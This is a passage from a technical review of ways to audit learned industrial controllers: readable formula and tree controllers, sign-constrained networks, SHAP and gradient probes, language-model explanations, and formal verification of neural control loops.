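| Reactor | 1.772 | 1.788 | 4.396 |
| Four linked tanks | 587.8 | 1,075 | 1,025 |
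| Extraction column | 43.11 | 57.05 | 2,148 |

The MPC had a perfect, noise-free model, which no real plant has, so its control costs are close to the best achievable. YANN nearly matched it on the reactor, but its control cost on the four tanks was 83 per cent higher. The best standard algorithm had a slightly lower control cost than YANN on the tanks but settled more than ten times as far from the target, and standard algorithms sometimes drove the tanks to infeasible levels. On the other two processes, YANN easily outperformed the standard algorithms with a quarter of the training episodes. The comparison omits the untrained linear law, so it does not show how much training contributed.

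Only part of the controller stays readable after training. The map of regions does not change, but the law in each region becomes a linear formula plus a small network. The auditor can plot how far the law in each region has moved from its original formula, and the engineers can cap that difference. Stability needs a fresh check because the original guarantee applied to the untrained law acting on a linear model, and Braniff and Tian describe as heuristic their confidence that training will not make things worse. Continuity also needs a fresh check. The original formulas agree where two regions meet, but nothing in the design forces the separately trained networks to agree there, so the valve could jump as the level crosses a boundary.

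### Searching for a short formula

Genetic programming starts with a population of random formulas, tests each one, keeps the best, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. Hein and Labisch used it at Siemens to improve temperature control in a simulated reactor (*Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor*, 2021). They first trained a network on 100 recorded batches to predict how the reactor responds. They then ran 100 generations of 500 formulas against this model. The formulas could use only basic arithmetic, the process variables and the values of those variables from up to 50 seconds earlier. The search returned the best formula at each level of complexity, and the researchers chose one after talking to process experts.

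The formula does not replace the PID controller. It adjusts the setpoint $\hat{T}$ that the PID controller receives, within fixed limits of 352 and 365 K. Converted from the published normalised units to kelvin, it is

$$\hat{T} = S + (S - T) - (T - T_{-30}) - 6.47$$

where $S$ is the temperature the operator wants, $T$ is the current temperature and $T_{-30}$ is the temperature 30 seconds ago. The formula starts from the target, adds the current shortfall, subtracts the recent rise and then subtracts a constant 6.47 K. The first two corrections have the right sign, since a hot or fast-warming reactor gets a lower setpoint.

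If the PID controller held its setpoint exactly, $T$ would equal $\hat{T}$ and the constant would make the reactor settle about 3.2 K below the target. The constant probably compensates for the default controller's tendency to overshoot while the reaction gives off heat, in which case it may not suit a product that reacts more gently. An auditor can find this offset by hand in a minute, but in a neural network it would be spread over thousands of weights.

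At four target temperatures, the formula reduced the deviation from the target by 0.3, 33.5, 37.7 and 30.1 per cent compared with the default PID controller. The smallest gain was at 352 K, where the lower limit kept the formula from cooling further. Hein and Labisch did not compare it with MPC or a neural policy, and the results come from a simulation. If the plant changes, engineers can rerun the search with the same cap on complexity and compare the old and new formulas term by term.

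### Imitating a network with a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the level is above 2.3 metres and then whether the inflow is above 4 litres per second. To make one from a network, engineers run the network, record its action in each state and fit a tree to the records. Small errors by the tree then lead it into states that the records do not cover because the network never visited them. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a standard remedy called DAgger, which also collects states that the tree visits, labels them with the actions the network would take and fits the tree again. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) fits the tree to maximise total reward instead of the number of actions that match the network's.

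How much performance a decision tree loses compared with a neural network depends on the task. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves (end points) to networks trained on standard benchmarks. The trees scored about as well as the networks on several simple tasks. On two simulated robots, one running and one walking, the trees scored 5,023 and 1,815, while the networks scored 8,898 and 3,917.

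A tree with 1,024 leaves is also hard to read. Anyone can follow one path through it, but few people could say what the whole tree does, so Ringer and Tokic pruned the trees. In a simulated spacecraft landing, the full tree earned 90 per cent of the network's reward, a version with 126 leaves earned 62 per cent, and one with 32 leaves earned 78 per cent. Scores varied so much between episodes that the 32-leaf tree's lead over the 126-leaf tree may be due to chance.

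In continuous control, trees with a fixed action at each leaf can also switch repeatedly between actions. If a tree sets the tank's valve to 40 per cent below 2 metres and 60 per cent above, the valve may keep moving between the two settings and wear out. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), which uses a tree to balance a pole, measures this switching and the largest deviation that results.

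Putting a formula in each leaf of a decision tree, instead of a constant, gives smoother control. *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (Mitrai, 2025) used this method to approximate MPC instead of a network, on a simulated reactor with one measured concentration. A tree with four leaves reproduced the MPC's flow commands with a mean error of 0.06 litres per minute, compared with 1.87 for a tree of the same depth with constant leaves. The four-leaf tree's closed-loop performance was comparable to the MPC's. The formulas are explicit but not easy to understand. In one region the correct flow is just 75 litres per minute, yet the fitted formula has four terms, three of them with exponentials, that add up to about 75.

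A more serious problem is that a tree can match the network almost perfectly on average and still differ from it in the cases that matter. Suppose a network controls the tank for 30 days, making a decision every 10 seconds, and the level is above 2.6 metres for a total of 20 minutes, or 120 of the 259,200 decisions. A tree that gets all 120 wrong and the rest right still agrees with the network 99.95 per cent of the time. Adding a branch for so few cases barely improves the fit, so ordinary fitting may leave it out, and pruning can remove it if it is there. Ringer and Tokic found that some rarely visited parts of a tree are crucial to performance, so their method tests the average reward before accepting a cut. That test protects a branch for high tank levels only if the test runs include high levels.

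The auditor therefore needs agreement figures for each dangerous region, based on states that engineers have deliberately sampled there. The audit also depends on which of the two models runs the plant. If the network does, the tree is only an explanation, and the network's actions may break a rule that the auditor reads in the tree. If the tree runs the plant, the auditor can examine the real controller, and a difference from the network matters only if the network's action was better. Running the tree is usually better if it performs well enough.

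Retraining a network makes the tree that imitated it obsolete, and the new tree may look quite different. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the network by optimising a tree directly for reward, so the controller remains a tree throughout training. They report results competitive with imitation.

### Making sure the response has the right sign

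Sometimes a plant needs a network's flexibility but can still insist on one readable property: that it responds in the right direction. Suppose 10 litres per second flow steadily into the tank, and the level is 5 centimetres above its setpoint. A correct controller raises the outflow by 10 litres per second for each metre of error. With a floor area of 2 square metres, the error $e$ in metres follows

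$$2\,\frac{de}{dt} = -0.01\,e$$

and halves about every 139 seconds. If the controller's gain has the wrong sign, the minus becomes a plus and the error doubles every 139 seconds. The higher the level, the further the controller closes the outlet. The level reaches the interlock at 2.8 metres after about 9 minutes, and if the interlock fails, the tank overflows after 10.

Suppliers of neural-network MPC ran into such sign errors as they sold it to process plants in the 1990s and 2000s. Their networks predicted plant records well, but where data were sparse or two inputs had always moved together, a slope could be wrong and steer MPC the wrong way. In 2000 Eric Hartman of Pavilion Technologies published a training method that adds a penalty when a slope leaves its permitted range. In 2005 Paul Turner and John Guiver of Aspen Technology proposed the bounded derivative network, which builds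 the limit into the equation. All three worked for suppliers, so their papers are better evidence that the fault existed than of how often it harmed a plant.

With one input $x$, a simplified version of the bounded derivative network is

$$f(x) = a x + \sum_j w_j \ln\cosh(v_j x + b_j)$$

Its slope is

$$f'(x) = a + \sum_j w_j v_j \tanh(v_j x + b_j)$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the slope cannot differ from $a$ by more than $\sum_j |w_j v_j|$. If $a$ is 5 and that sum is 3, the slope stays between 2 and 8 for every input, including inputs far outside the training data. An auditor can confirm this by computing the sum, and the guarantee still holds after retraining as long as the training software enforces the limit. A penalty is weaker because it acts only at the points where training checks the slope.

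The constraint helps only if the engineers know the process well enough to set it correctly. In the reactor that Bloor and colleagues simulated, warming the jacket raises the product concentration up to a point, after which a second reaction consumes the product faster than the first one makes it. Near this peak, the controller's gain has to shrink and may have to change sign. The fixed PID controller and the original adaptive one both kept a large positive gain there and became unstable, scoring −6.81 and −4.04. After training that included the peak, the adaptive controller lowered its gain and scored −2.07. A constraint that forced a positive response everywhere would have given the controller the wrong sign beyond the peak.

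The auditor should therefore establish the sign of the process's own response across the whole operating envelope, from the chemistry or from step tests. Where the sign changes, the plant can either set a separate constraint on each side of the peak or keep the envelope away from it. A controller whose response has the right sign can still be unstable, because too strong a response combined with a delay can make the level oscillate.

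### What readability costs

If a free-form network can represent every short formula, the best network must score at least as well as the best formula on the training measure. Restricting the controller to short formulas may still help in practice, because training is not guaranteed to find the best network and often scores policies on an imperfect model of the plant.

*Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) compares formulas with neural policies trained on the same learned models, testing both on the true dynamics. The tasks included balancing a pole on a cart and a Siemens benchmark with the delays, noise and hidden variables typical of industrial equipment. The networks generally did better on the learned models, but on the true dynamics typical formulas beat them once the formulas reached a complexity score of 11, where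 each variable, constant, addition or multiplication counts as one. The paper concludes that the networks had learned to exploit errors in the models, which short formulas have less freedom to do.

Fitting formulas to imitate the finished networks worked fairly well on the easiest task but failed on the industrial benchmark. A team that wants a readable formula should therefore search for one from the start rather than count on extracting one from a network later.

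The results for recipes and PID loops both favor the readable designs, but they may overstate the advantage. In the recipe comparison, 230 of 288 networks could not finish a set of test batches, so the result reflects the difficulty of training them as much as the value of a recipe. A better-trained network might close the gap. MPC is the harder benchmark, and with an exact model it beat both the recipe controllers and YANN. The robot results show that readability can greatly reduce performance in tasks with many interacting movements, and the same may be true in a plant with dozens of tightly coupled loops.

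So the claim that readable controllers perform worse is too general, and the evidence for a single reactor or tank mostly contradicts it. But none of these studies tested its controllers on a working plant, and they measured readability only by counting leaves or terms, if at all. Hein's doctoral thesis calls the choice of the most interpretable form "highly subjective" and dependent on the application. A control engineer may prefer an equation, while an operator may prefer a recipe.

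A plant can measure how much performance it would lose by choosing a readable controller. It can train one and a free-form network on the same data, then test both on a simulator that neither used in training. The test should also include the existing PID controller, and MPC if a good model exists. If the network uses 1 per cent less energy than the readable controller, the extra auditing could easily cost more than the energy saved. If it uses 15 per cent less, the plant has a reason to accept a controller that nobody can read, and the auditor needs another way to find out what it does.

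## Probing a trained controller

An auditor who cannot read a controller's rules can still feed it chosen inputs and record its actions. With access to the network's weights, the auditor can also calculate how sensitive each action is to each input. These tests work on an already trained network and can reveal a response in the wrong direction or a dependence on an irrelevant sensor, but the results are easy to overinterpret.

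### A controller for compressed air

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applies three probing methods to a controller for a tool factory's compressed air. The factory has three 30 kW compressors, two with variable speed and one that is either on or off, and about 5 cubic metres of storage. The network receives the pressure, a forecast of air demand and each compressor's current level, and it outputs a setpoint for each compressor. The simplest version has one variable-speed compressor and a forecast of one 5-second step. The other versions have all three compressors and forecasts of one, three or five steps.

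The reward is

$$R = -(C_{\text{energy}} + P_{\text{pressure}} + P_{\text{switching}})$$

The first term is the cost of electricity, and the last penalises switching the fixed-speed compressor too often. The pressure term is $\alpha \max(0,\ p/p_{\text{ref}} - 1)$, which is zero whenever the pressure $p$ is below its reference value. As written, the reward formula gives the highest possible reward to a policy that leaves every compressor off while the factory runs out of air. The trained controller doesn't do that, so presumably something outside the formula prevents it, such as a rule that ends a training run when pressure falls too low. An auditor should identify this safeguard, because the factory's protection against low pressure depends on it.

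The researchers trained the controller in a simulator fitted to about two weeks of plant measurements, then tested it against recorded demand. On the representative day they show, it kept a lower average pressure than the installed controller, stayed below the 8 bar limit and used about 4 per cent less energy. However, the compressors in this test were simulated, and much of the simulated advantage disappeared on the real plant at Darmstadt. One day is therefore weak evidence of a 4 per cent saving, and the study is more useful as a demonstration of probing.

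### Input sweeps

For the first method, Bezold and colleagues fixed the pressure at 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 or 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity. Output rose smoothly with demand when there was one compressor, but with three it rose in steps as the controller brought in more machines, much as a conventional scheduler would. At lower pressures, the controller responded to rising demand with more output.

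A sweep shows the direction and size of a response in the plant's own units, so it is the best place for an auditor to start. Its results depend on which values the auditor fixes. Three of the five pressures here were above the 8 bar limit and only one was below it, so these sweeps mostly test how the controller behaves when pressure is high. An auditor would also test lower pressures, down to the lowest the tools can tolerate.

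Sweeping all the inputs at once soon becomes impractical as their number grows. The version with three compressors and one forecast value has five inputs, so trying 20 values of each takes 3.2 million queries, which is easy for a small network. The version with five forecast values has nine inputs and would need 512 billion queries.

### Average gradients

The second method measures how much the action changes when one input changes slightly. For input $j$, the researchers averaged the size of this gradient over 800 random states:

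$$G_j = \frac{1}{800}\sum_{i=1}^{800}\left|\frac{\partial \pi(s_i)}{\partial s_j}\right|$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $s_i$ is one of the states. Pressure had the highest score in every version. With three compressors, the first forecast value had the second-highest score, while later forecast values and the compressor levels scored low.

Taking the absolute value of the gradients removes their sign, so a controller that always cuts output when pressure rises gets the same score as one that always raises output by the same amount, although the second is dangerous. The auditor should therefore also ask for the signed gradients and the share of states in which the sign is wrong.

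The gradient can also be close to zero for an input that matters a great deal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034. Similarly, a compressor near full output may show almost no sensitivity to pressure, even if low pressure is why it is running so hard.

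### Shapley values by hand

SHAP, the third method, estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the inputs, and the result to divide is the difference between the controller's action and its action at some baseline. As Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) explain in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, an input's share is the average change it makes when the inputs join one at a time, over every possible order:

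$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\Big[v(B_i \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i)\Big]$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of inputs, $O$ runs over all orders of the inputs, and $B_i$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in $O$. The function $v$ takes a set of inputs and gives the controller's output when those inputs have their actual values and the rest have baseline values.

Take a controller $u = p \times d$, where $p$ is the pressure shortfall and $d$ is the demand, both scaled from 0 to 1. At $(1,1)$ the output is 1. Two baselines give these contributions:

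| Baseline $(p, d)$ | Which input changes first | Credit to $p$ | Credit to $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $p$ | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | $d$ | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | $p$ | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | $d$ | 1 | 0 |

Starting from $(0,0)$, changing one input alone doesn't change the action, so whichever input changes second gets all the credit. Averaging over both orders gives each input 0.5. If we start from $(0,1)$ instead, demand is already at 1, so $p$ gets 1 and $d$ gets 0. Both answers are correct. The first compares the action with what the controller would do in an idle factory, and the second with what it would do in a busy factory whose pressure is fine.

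In practice SHAP usually averages over many baseline states, called the background set. If half of them were $(0,0)$ and half $(0,1)$, $p$ would get 0.75 and $d$ would get 0.25. Scores for real models can be just as sensitive to the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of a related method, integrated gradients, where replacing a zero baseline with an average one could reverse the sign of most inputs' scores. An auditor therefore needs to know the background set to interpret a SHAP chart.

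### What SHAP showed about the compressors

Bezold and colleagues used 1,024 random background states and 120 test states, and reported the results at three levels. The global level averages the size of each input's contribution, and pressure again had the largest average in every version. In the one-compressor version, that average was 0.374, on a scale where 1 is the compressor's maximum setpoint.

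The pattern level plots each input's contribution against its value. Low pressure raised output and high pressure reduced it, in a nearly linear relationship, and higher forecast demand raised output. At the single-decision level, the researchers combined minimum, nominal and maximum pressure with forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 per cent. Pressure and the first forecast value were usually the main contributors, in the expected directions. Both levels show whether an input raises or lowers output, which the average gradients do not.

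With three compressors and three forecast values, the SHAP and gradient rankings disagree. SHAP ranks the first compressor's level above the first forecast value, whereas the gradients rank that forecast value above every compressor level. A gradient measures how steeply the controller's output changes with an input. For a controller that is a straight-line formula, an input's SHAP value is this slope multiplied by the input's distance from its background average, so an input with a small slope can still rank high if it varies a lot. Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

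The disagreement weakens the study's claim that compressor levels are secondary, and so does the researchers' choice to attribute the total output of all the compressors. Suppose a high level on the first compressor makes the controller move 0.3 units of output from that machine to the second. The contributions of −0.3 and +0.3 cancel, and the input gets a score of zero even though it determines which machine runs. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that Shapley's axioms require a separate attribution for each output. An auditor should ask for these separate attributions before anyone adds them together.

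### The agent with five training iterations

Bezold and colleagues also ran SHAP on an agent that had trained for only five iterations, again with three compressors and three forecast values. The first compressor's level ranked as the most important input, ahead of pressure and the forecast. They call this ranking incorrect and conclude that attributions are meaningful only once a policy performs reasonably well. But the ranking may accurately describe the early agent. A barely trained network could easily respond more to a compressor's level than to the pressure, in which case the strange ranking is a useful warning about the controller.

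The comparison with the barely trained agent shows that the ranking could have come out differently. If that agent had also put pressure first, the result might have come from the scaling of the inputs or from SHAP itself, and would not have been evidence that training had worked. Sarpong and Commey describe a stricter check, in which researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers and see whether the attributions change. Guided backpropagation, a method for highlighting the important parts of an image, failed this check. Sarpong and Commey call the check necessary but not sufficient.

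The input that ranked first for the untrained agent is the same one that SHAP ranked above the forecast for the trained agent, so some of its importance may come from the random starting weights or the choice of test states. Repeating the training from several random starts would help settle this.

An agent with five iterations of training is also easy to tell apart from a well-trained one. A well-trained controller might still respond to pressure in the wrong direction in 1 per cent of the input space, and pressure would still rank first. A set of 120 random test states would have a 30 per cent chance of missing the faulty region, or an 89 per cent chance if the region covered 0.1 per cent of the space. A better test of the probes would be to train a copy of the controller with a known fault and see whether they find it. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar protocol for text classifiers,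 in which researchers plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether attribution methods detect it.

A plausible explanation does not prove that a controller is sound. Bezold and colleagues conclude that their controller is "operationally safe" and suitable for deployment, but the evidence supports the more cautious statement in their introduction, where they call for more research on rare and adversarial conditions before anyone fully endorses such controllers for safety-critical systems.

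### Impossible inputs and correlated sensors

When SHAP replaces some inputs with background values, it can create states that never occur. Suppose the example tank has two level sensors that normally agree. SHAP may then query the network with one reading 2.5 metres and the other 1 metre, a combination that was never in the training data. The compressor study may have a similar problem. If its random sampling drew the three forecast values independently, many test states had demand jumping up and down within 15 seconds.

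One remedy is to fill in the missing inputs with values that fit the known ones. Beechey and colleagues prefer this conditional method because they think a policy's response to an impossible state can't be interpreted. But the method can give credit to an input that the network ignores. Suppose the controller is $u = x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two sensors' deviations from the average level, and both are 1. Replacing the inputs separately gives the first sensor a credit of 1 and the second a credit of 0. The conditional method gives each sensor 0.5, because either reading is enough to predict the action. An auditor who wants to know which sensor moves the valve needs the result from replacing the inputs separately.

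The conditional method can also hide a serious fault. The controller $u = 10x_1 - 9x_2$ behaves like $u = x_1$ when the sensors agree, and the conditional method again gives each input a score of 0.5. But if the second sensor reads 0.1 metres too low, the controller acts as if the level were 0.9 metres higher than it is. Replacing the inputs separately reveals the problem by giving scores of 10 and −9. A frozen gauge can produce combinations of readings that are impossible with healthy sensors, so auditors should test such combinations deliberately and report the results separately from those for normal operation.

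User preference is a poor guide to the right method. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated as clearest a variant that treats every missing input as independent, which makes impossible combinations of inputs more common. *ReShap* (2026) avoids most of these combinations by running the trained policy, recording every state it visits and computing Shapley values on those states. The auditor still has to add states from rare emergencies, as with decision trees fitted to recorded states.

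### From single actions to closed-loop behaviour

All of these probes show what the controller does in one given state, not how it behaves in closed loop. Bezold and colleagues also plotted SHAP values over time, varying demand at constant pressure and then pressure at constant demand. They call these closed-loop trajectories, but when the pressure is held constant, the controller's actions cannot affect it. In their simulator, a supply shortfall of 0.01 cubic metres per second lowers the pressure by about 0.08 bar every 5 seconds, and the controller would have to respond to that change. These sweeps therefore cannot rule out oscillation caused by too strong a response.

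Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, measured how much the two kinds of accuracy can differ. They fitted readable if-then rules to a controller that balances a pendulum, then used the rules in place of the controller. The table gives average errors over 50 cases.

| Data used to fit the rules | Error in the action | Error in the resulting angle |
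|---|---|---|
| Whole range of states | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
| States near the starting point | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| Nearby states, then the whole range as well | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| As above, then the pendulum's actual motion | 2.5 | 0.0012 |

Fitting the rules to nearby states cut the error in the action by about 95 per cent, but the rules then reproduced the motion slightly worse because the pendulum soon left that region. An auditor who relies on a simplified copy of a controller should run the copy in closed loop and compare its results with the original's.

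The compressor network includes a long short-term memory (LSTM) unit, which carries information forward from earlier inputs. Bezold and colleagues nevertheless describe the policy as Markovian, meaning that its action depends only on the current state. If the memory does affect the action, a sweep that clears the memory before each query shows only how the controller behaves just after a restart. The auditor should repeat the important sweeps after several input histories, such as ten minutes of rising demand.

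An input can also change an action without changing the result. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that turns right because a road sign points right, when a left turn would get there by an equally long route. The sign explains the turn but doesn't affect the distance travelled. Similarly, an input that decides which of two identical compressors runs may not affect pressure or cost. Beechey and colleagues' earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), makes the general point that Shapley values for a policy explain its decisions, not its performance.

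An MPC controller may act solely because of what it predicts will happen. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) describes a greenhouse at 22 °C with a limit of 25 °C. The controller starts cooling because it predicts that sunshine will otherwise bring the temperature to 28 °C. SHAP applied to the current state would miss this, although it can attribute an action to a forecast that is one of the inputs, as in the compressor study. The paper's method finds the limit that seems to be driving the action, then checks by solving the control problem again. In the greenhouse tests, its explanations scored 0.478 for agreement with human-written answers, compared with 0.311 for LIME, a method that fits a simple formula around one state. Calibration for each application raised the score to about 0.88. The method needs access to the optimisation problem, so it doesn't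 yet work on a network that chooses actions directly.

### Explanations written by language models

Several groups use language models to turn these results into plain sentences. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a learned controller on a simulated process with four connected tanks and two pumps. A user types a question, and the system chooses among SHAP, a breakdown of the expected reward, and a simulation of what would have happened under different actions. On 90 test questions, GPT-4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, chose the right type of tool 97.5 per cent of the time when its prompt included examples. The researchers assessed the explanations only qualitatively.

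For an auditor, the simulations are the most valuable part, because they run in closed loop. In this process a tank's level sometimes moves away from a new setpoint before moving towards it, which looks like a sign error. When a user asked for the opposite action over 200 seconds, the simulated control was worse overall. This suggests that the initial movement comes from how the tanks are connected, not from a controller error.

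Fluent explanations can hide errors in the numbers they describe. The supplement to *TalkToAgent* reports a correction to the paper's SHAP code that changed the values slightly but not the main conclusions. The language model had already explained the uncorrected values, and nothing in its text suggested a problem.

The language model can also introduce errors. Yin and colleagues publish a summary that GPT-5.2 wrote from their pendulum rules. At low speed, the rules apply a negative force when the pendulum leans negatively and a positive force when it leans positively. In the summary, the controller pushes "right or left depending on whether the pendulum leans negatively or positively". If positive means right, as it usually does, the summary has the direction backwards.

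*Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) describes a safer arrangement for plant monitoring. Conventional detectors decide whether an odd reading comes from the process, the instrument or corrupted data, and a local language model only writes the explanation. Software then checks that the explanation names the same cause, uses only numbers found in the evidence and recommends an action that belongs to that cause. If a check fails, the operator gets a fixed template instead. These checks limit what the model can invent, but they cannot correct faulty evidence. A similar system for controllers would also need to check directions, because the pendulum summary contains no wrong numbers. Tests on people are still needed to find out whether such explanations help operators.

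### Looking inside the network

Researchers have begun to study what the internal signals of control and forecasting networks represent. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, show mathematically that the memory of a recurrent policy can track how the expected future reward changes with the state. If this held for a plant controller, an auditor might be able to read from its memory which variables it treats as lowering future reward, including ones it can't measure directly. But their experiments used simulated walking robots, and the clearest results came from networks trained with an extra objective that encouraged this structure. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that repeating cycles appear in the memory of fully trained policies. A missing cycle might one day be a useful warning sign, but nobody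 seems to have tested this on a process controller.

For sensor data, the closest work is on general forecasting models. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal signals into many simpler features, to the forecasting model Chronos. Removing a single feature made the forecasts worse in all 392 trials, and a few features had far more effect than the rest. But *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) found that amplifying the main features in another forecasting network barely changed its forecasts. An auditor therefore has to change a feature and measure the effect, because a feature with a recognisable meaning may have little influence on the output.

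Tools for this work also fit controllers poorly. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that most of them come from language processing and are badly suited to tracing how the environment, the network's memory and its actions affect one another. For now, an auditor can learn more about a plant controller from sweeps and closed-loop simulations than from its internal features.

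## Proving that a controller stays within limits

Sweeps and simulations check only the inputs that engineers choose, whereas formal verification covers every input in a stated range. Engineers write the requirement as a mathematical statement and give it to a program along with the network. The program proves the statement, finds an input that violates it (a counterexample), or runs out of time. A proof establishes only the statement as written, so engineers have to word it carefully before running the program.

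### Turning a plant requirement into a property

In the sign-error example, the tank's normal inflow is 10 litres per second, and the controller adds 10 litres per second of outflow for every metre of excess level. In the sequence from Fink and colleagues, the safety engineer sets the rule that the tank must not overflow. The control engineer turns this rule into a limit that the level must stay below the interlock's 2.8 metres as long as the inflow is between 9 and 11 litres per second. The formal methods specialist can then express this limit for a tool in two ways.

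A one-step property concerns the network alone. For example, the network must command an outflow of at least 11 litres per second for every measured level from 2.1 to 3 metres. Such properties have the form

$$x \in X \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in Y$$

where $f$ is the policy, $X$ is a set of inputs and $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs. A property of the loop concerns every later state of the plant:

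$$x_t \in X_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for all } t$$

Proving it takes a model of the tank as well as the network, because each action changes the next measurement.

Fink and colleagues warn that control engineers and formal methods specialists often misunderstand one another. The engineers think about convergence and stability, while the specialists think in logical formulas. A rule that the temperature must never exceed 60 °C translates directly into a formula, but a rule that it should stabilise around 30 °C needs a tolerance, a deadline and a list of disturbances before any tool can check it. Writing these rules will probably take several rounds of revision.

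Writing requirements this way can be worthwhile even when the controller has no neural network. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes how CERN checked the program that keeps people out of radiation areas at the GSI accelerator centre in Germany. GSI engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team developed the program and another verified it. Formalising the requirements removed ambiguities, and the developers corrected several places where the program differed from the requirements. An auditor could ask for the same separation of teams, because a developer who also writes the properties to be checked may repeat a misunderstanding that is already in the controller.

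### A proof by hand

Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$u = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

ReLU, the most common building block of these networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The input $x$ runs from 0 to 1, and the requirement is $u \le 0.6$.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes the range of each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the difference lies between −0.5 and 1. An upper bound of 1 doesn't show whether the true maximum is above or below 0.6. The bound is loose because it allows the first term to be 1 while the second is 0, which would require $x$ to be 1 and at most 0.5 at the same time.

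We now split the range at 0.5 and keep the formulas. Below 0.5, the second term is zero, so $u = x$, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, both terms are active, so $u = x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. The maximum is exactly 0.5, which proves that the controller meets the requirement.

Splitting without the formulas is much less effective. On the upper half, plain intervals again give a bound of 1. Cutting that half into five pieces of width 0.1 lowers the bound to 0.6, which is just enough. But the number of pieces multiplies with every extra input, as in input sweeps.

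Current tools reduce the splitting by replacing each ReLU with straight lines that bound it. For any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, ReLU$(z)$ is never less than $\alpha z$. In the example this gives

$$u \le x - \alpha(x - 0.5) \le 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

A slope of 0 again gives the useless bound of 1, a slope of 0.5 gives 0.75, and a slope of 1 gives 0.5, which proves the requirement without splitting. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically and splits the problem only where the bounds are still too loose (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It can process many pieces in parallel on a graphics processor.

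### Exact encodings

Mixed-integer programming gives an exact answer by adding a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU. In the example, let $y$ stand for the second term and let $\delta$ be 1 if that unit is active and 0 if it is not. Four inequalities then describe the unit completely:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x - 0.5, \qquad y \le 0.5\,\delta, \qquad y \le x - 0.5\,\delta$$

A solver maximises $x - y$ under these conditions and finds a maximum of 0.5 for either value of $\delta$. *Verification of Neural-Network-Based Explicit Control Systems Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) proposes using such encodings to check a controller before it goes into service. A solver can find the largest difference between the network's action and that of the controller it imitates, and the most extreme states the plant can reach.

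A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver treats the same problem as one of logic. It looks for an $x$ between 0 and 1 with $u > 0.6$ and either returns one or shows that none exists.

Both methods can be slow. Each ReLU that may be on or off doubles the number of combinations, so a network with 32 of them has about 4.3 billion. Solvers rule out most combinations without examining them, but how many they can rule out varies greatly between networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) notes that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

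### Following the loop through time

A tool can prove properties of the control loop by calculating every state the plant could reach. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes two steps that repeat at every control interval. The tool bounds the network's output over all the states the plant might currently be in, then uses the plant's equations to calculate all the states the plant could be in at the next interval.

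Suppose the tank's controller follows its intended rule exactly, updates every 10 seconds and holds the outflow constant in between. Let $e$ be the level error in metres and $w$ the inflow's departure from 10 litres per second, expressed in cubic metres per second. With a floor area of 2 square metres,

$$e_{k+1} = e_k + 5w_k - 0.05\,e_k = 0.95\,e_k + 5w_k$$

If the inflow varies by up to 1 litre per second, $5w_k$ is at most 0.005 metres either way. A level that starts within 2 centimetres of the setpoint then always stays within 10 centimetres of it. But if a tool treats the two $e_k$ terms in the first expression as unrelated, its error bound grows by 5 per cent plus half a centimetre at every step. After 42 steps, or 7 minutes, its upper bound on the level passes the interlock at 2.8 metres, so it fails to prove that a safe controller is safe. Better tools keep track of how the terms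 depend on each other, but some approximation error remains and accumulates. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, points out that this limits the number of steps the method can cover.

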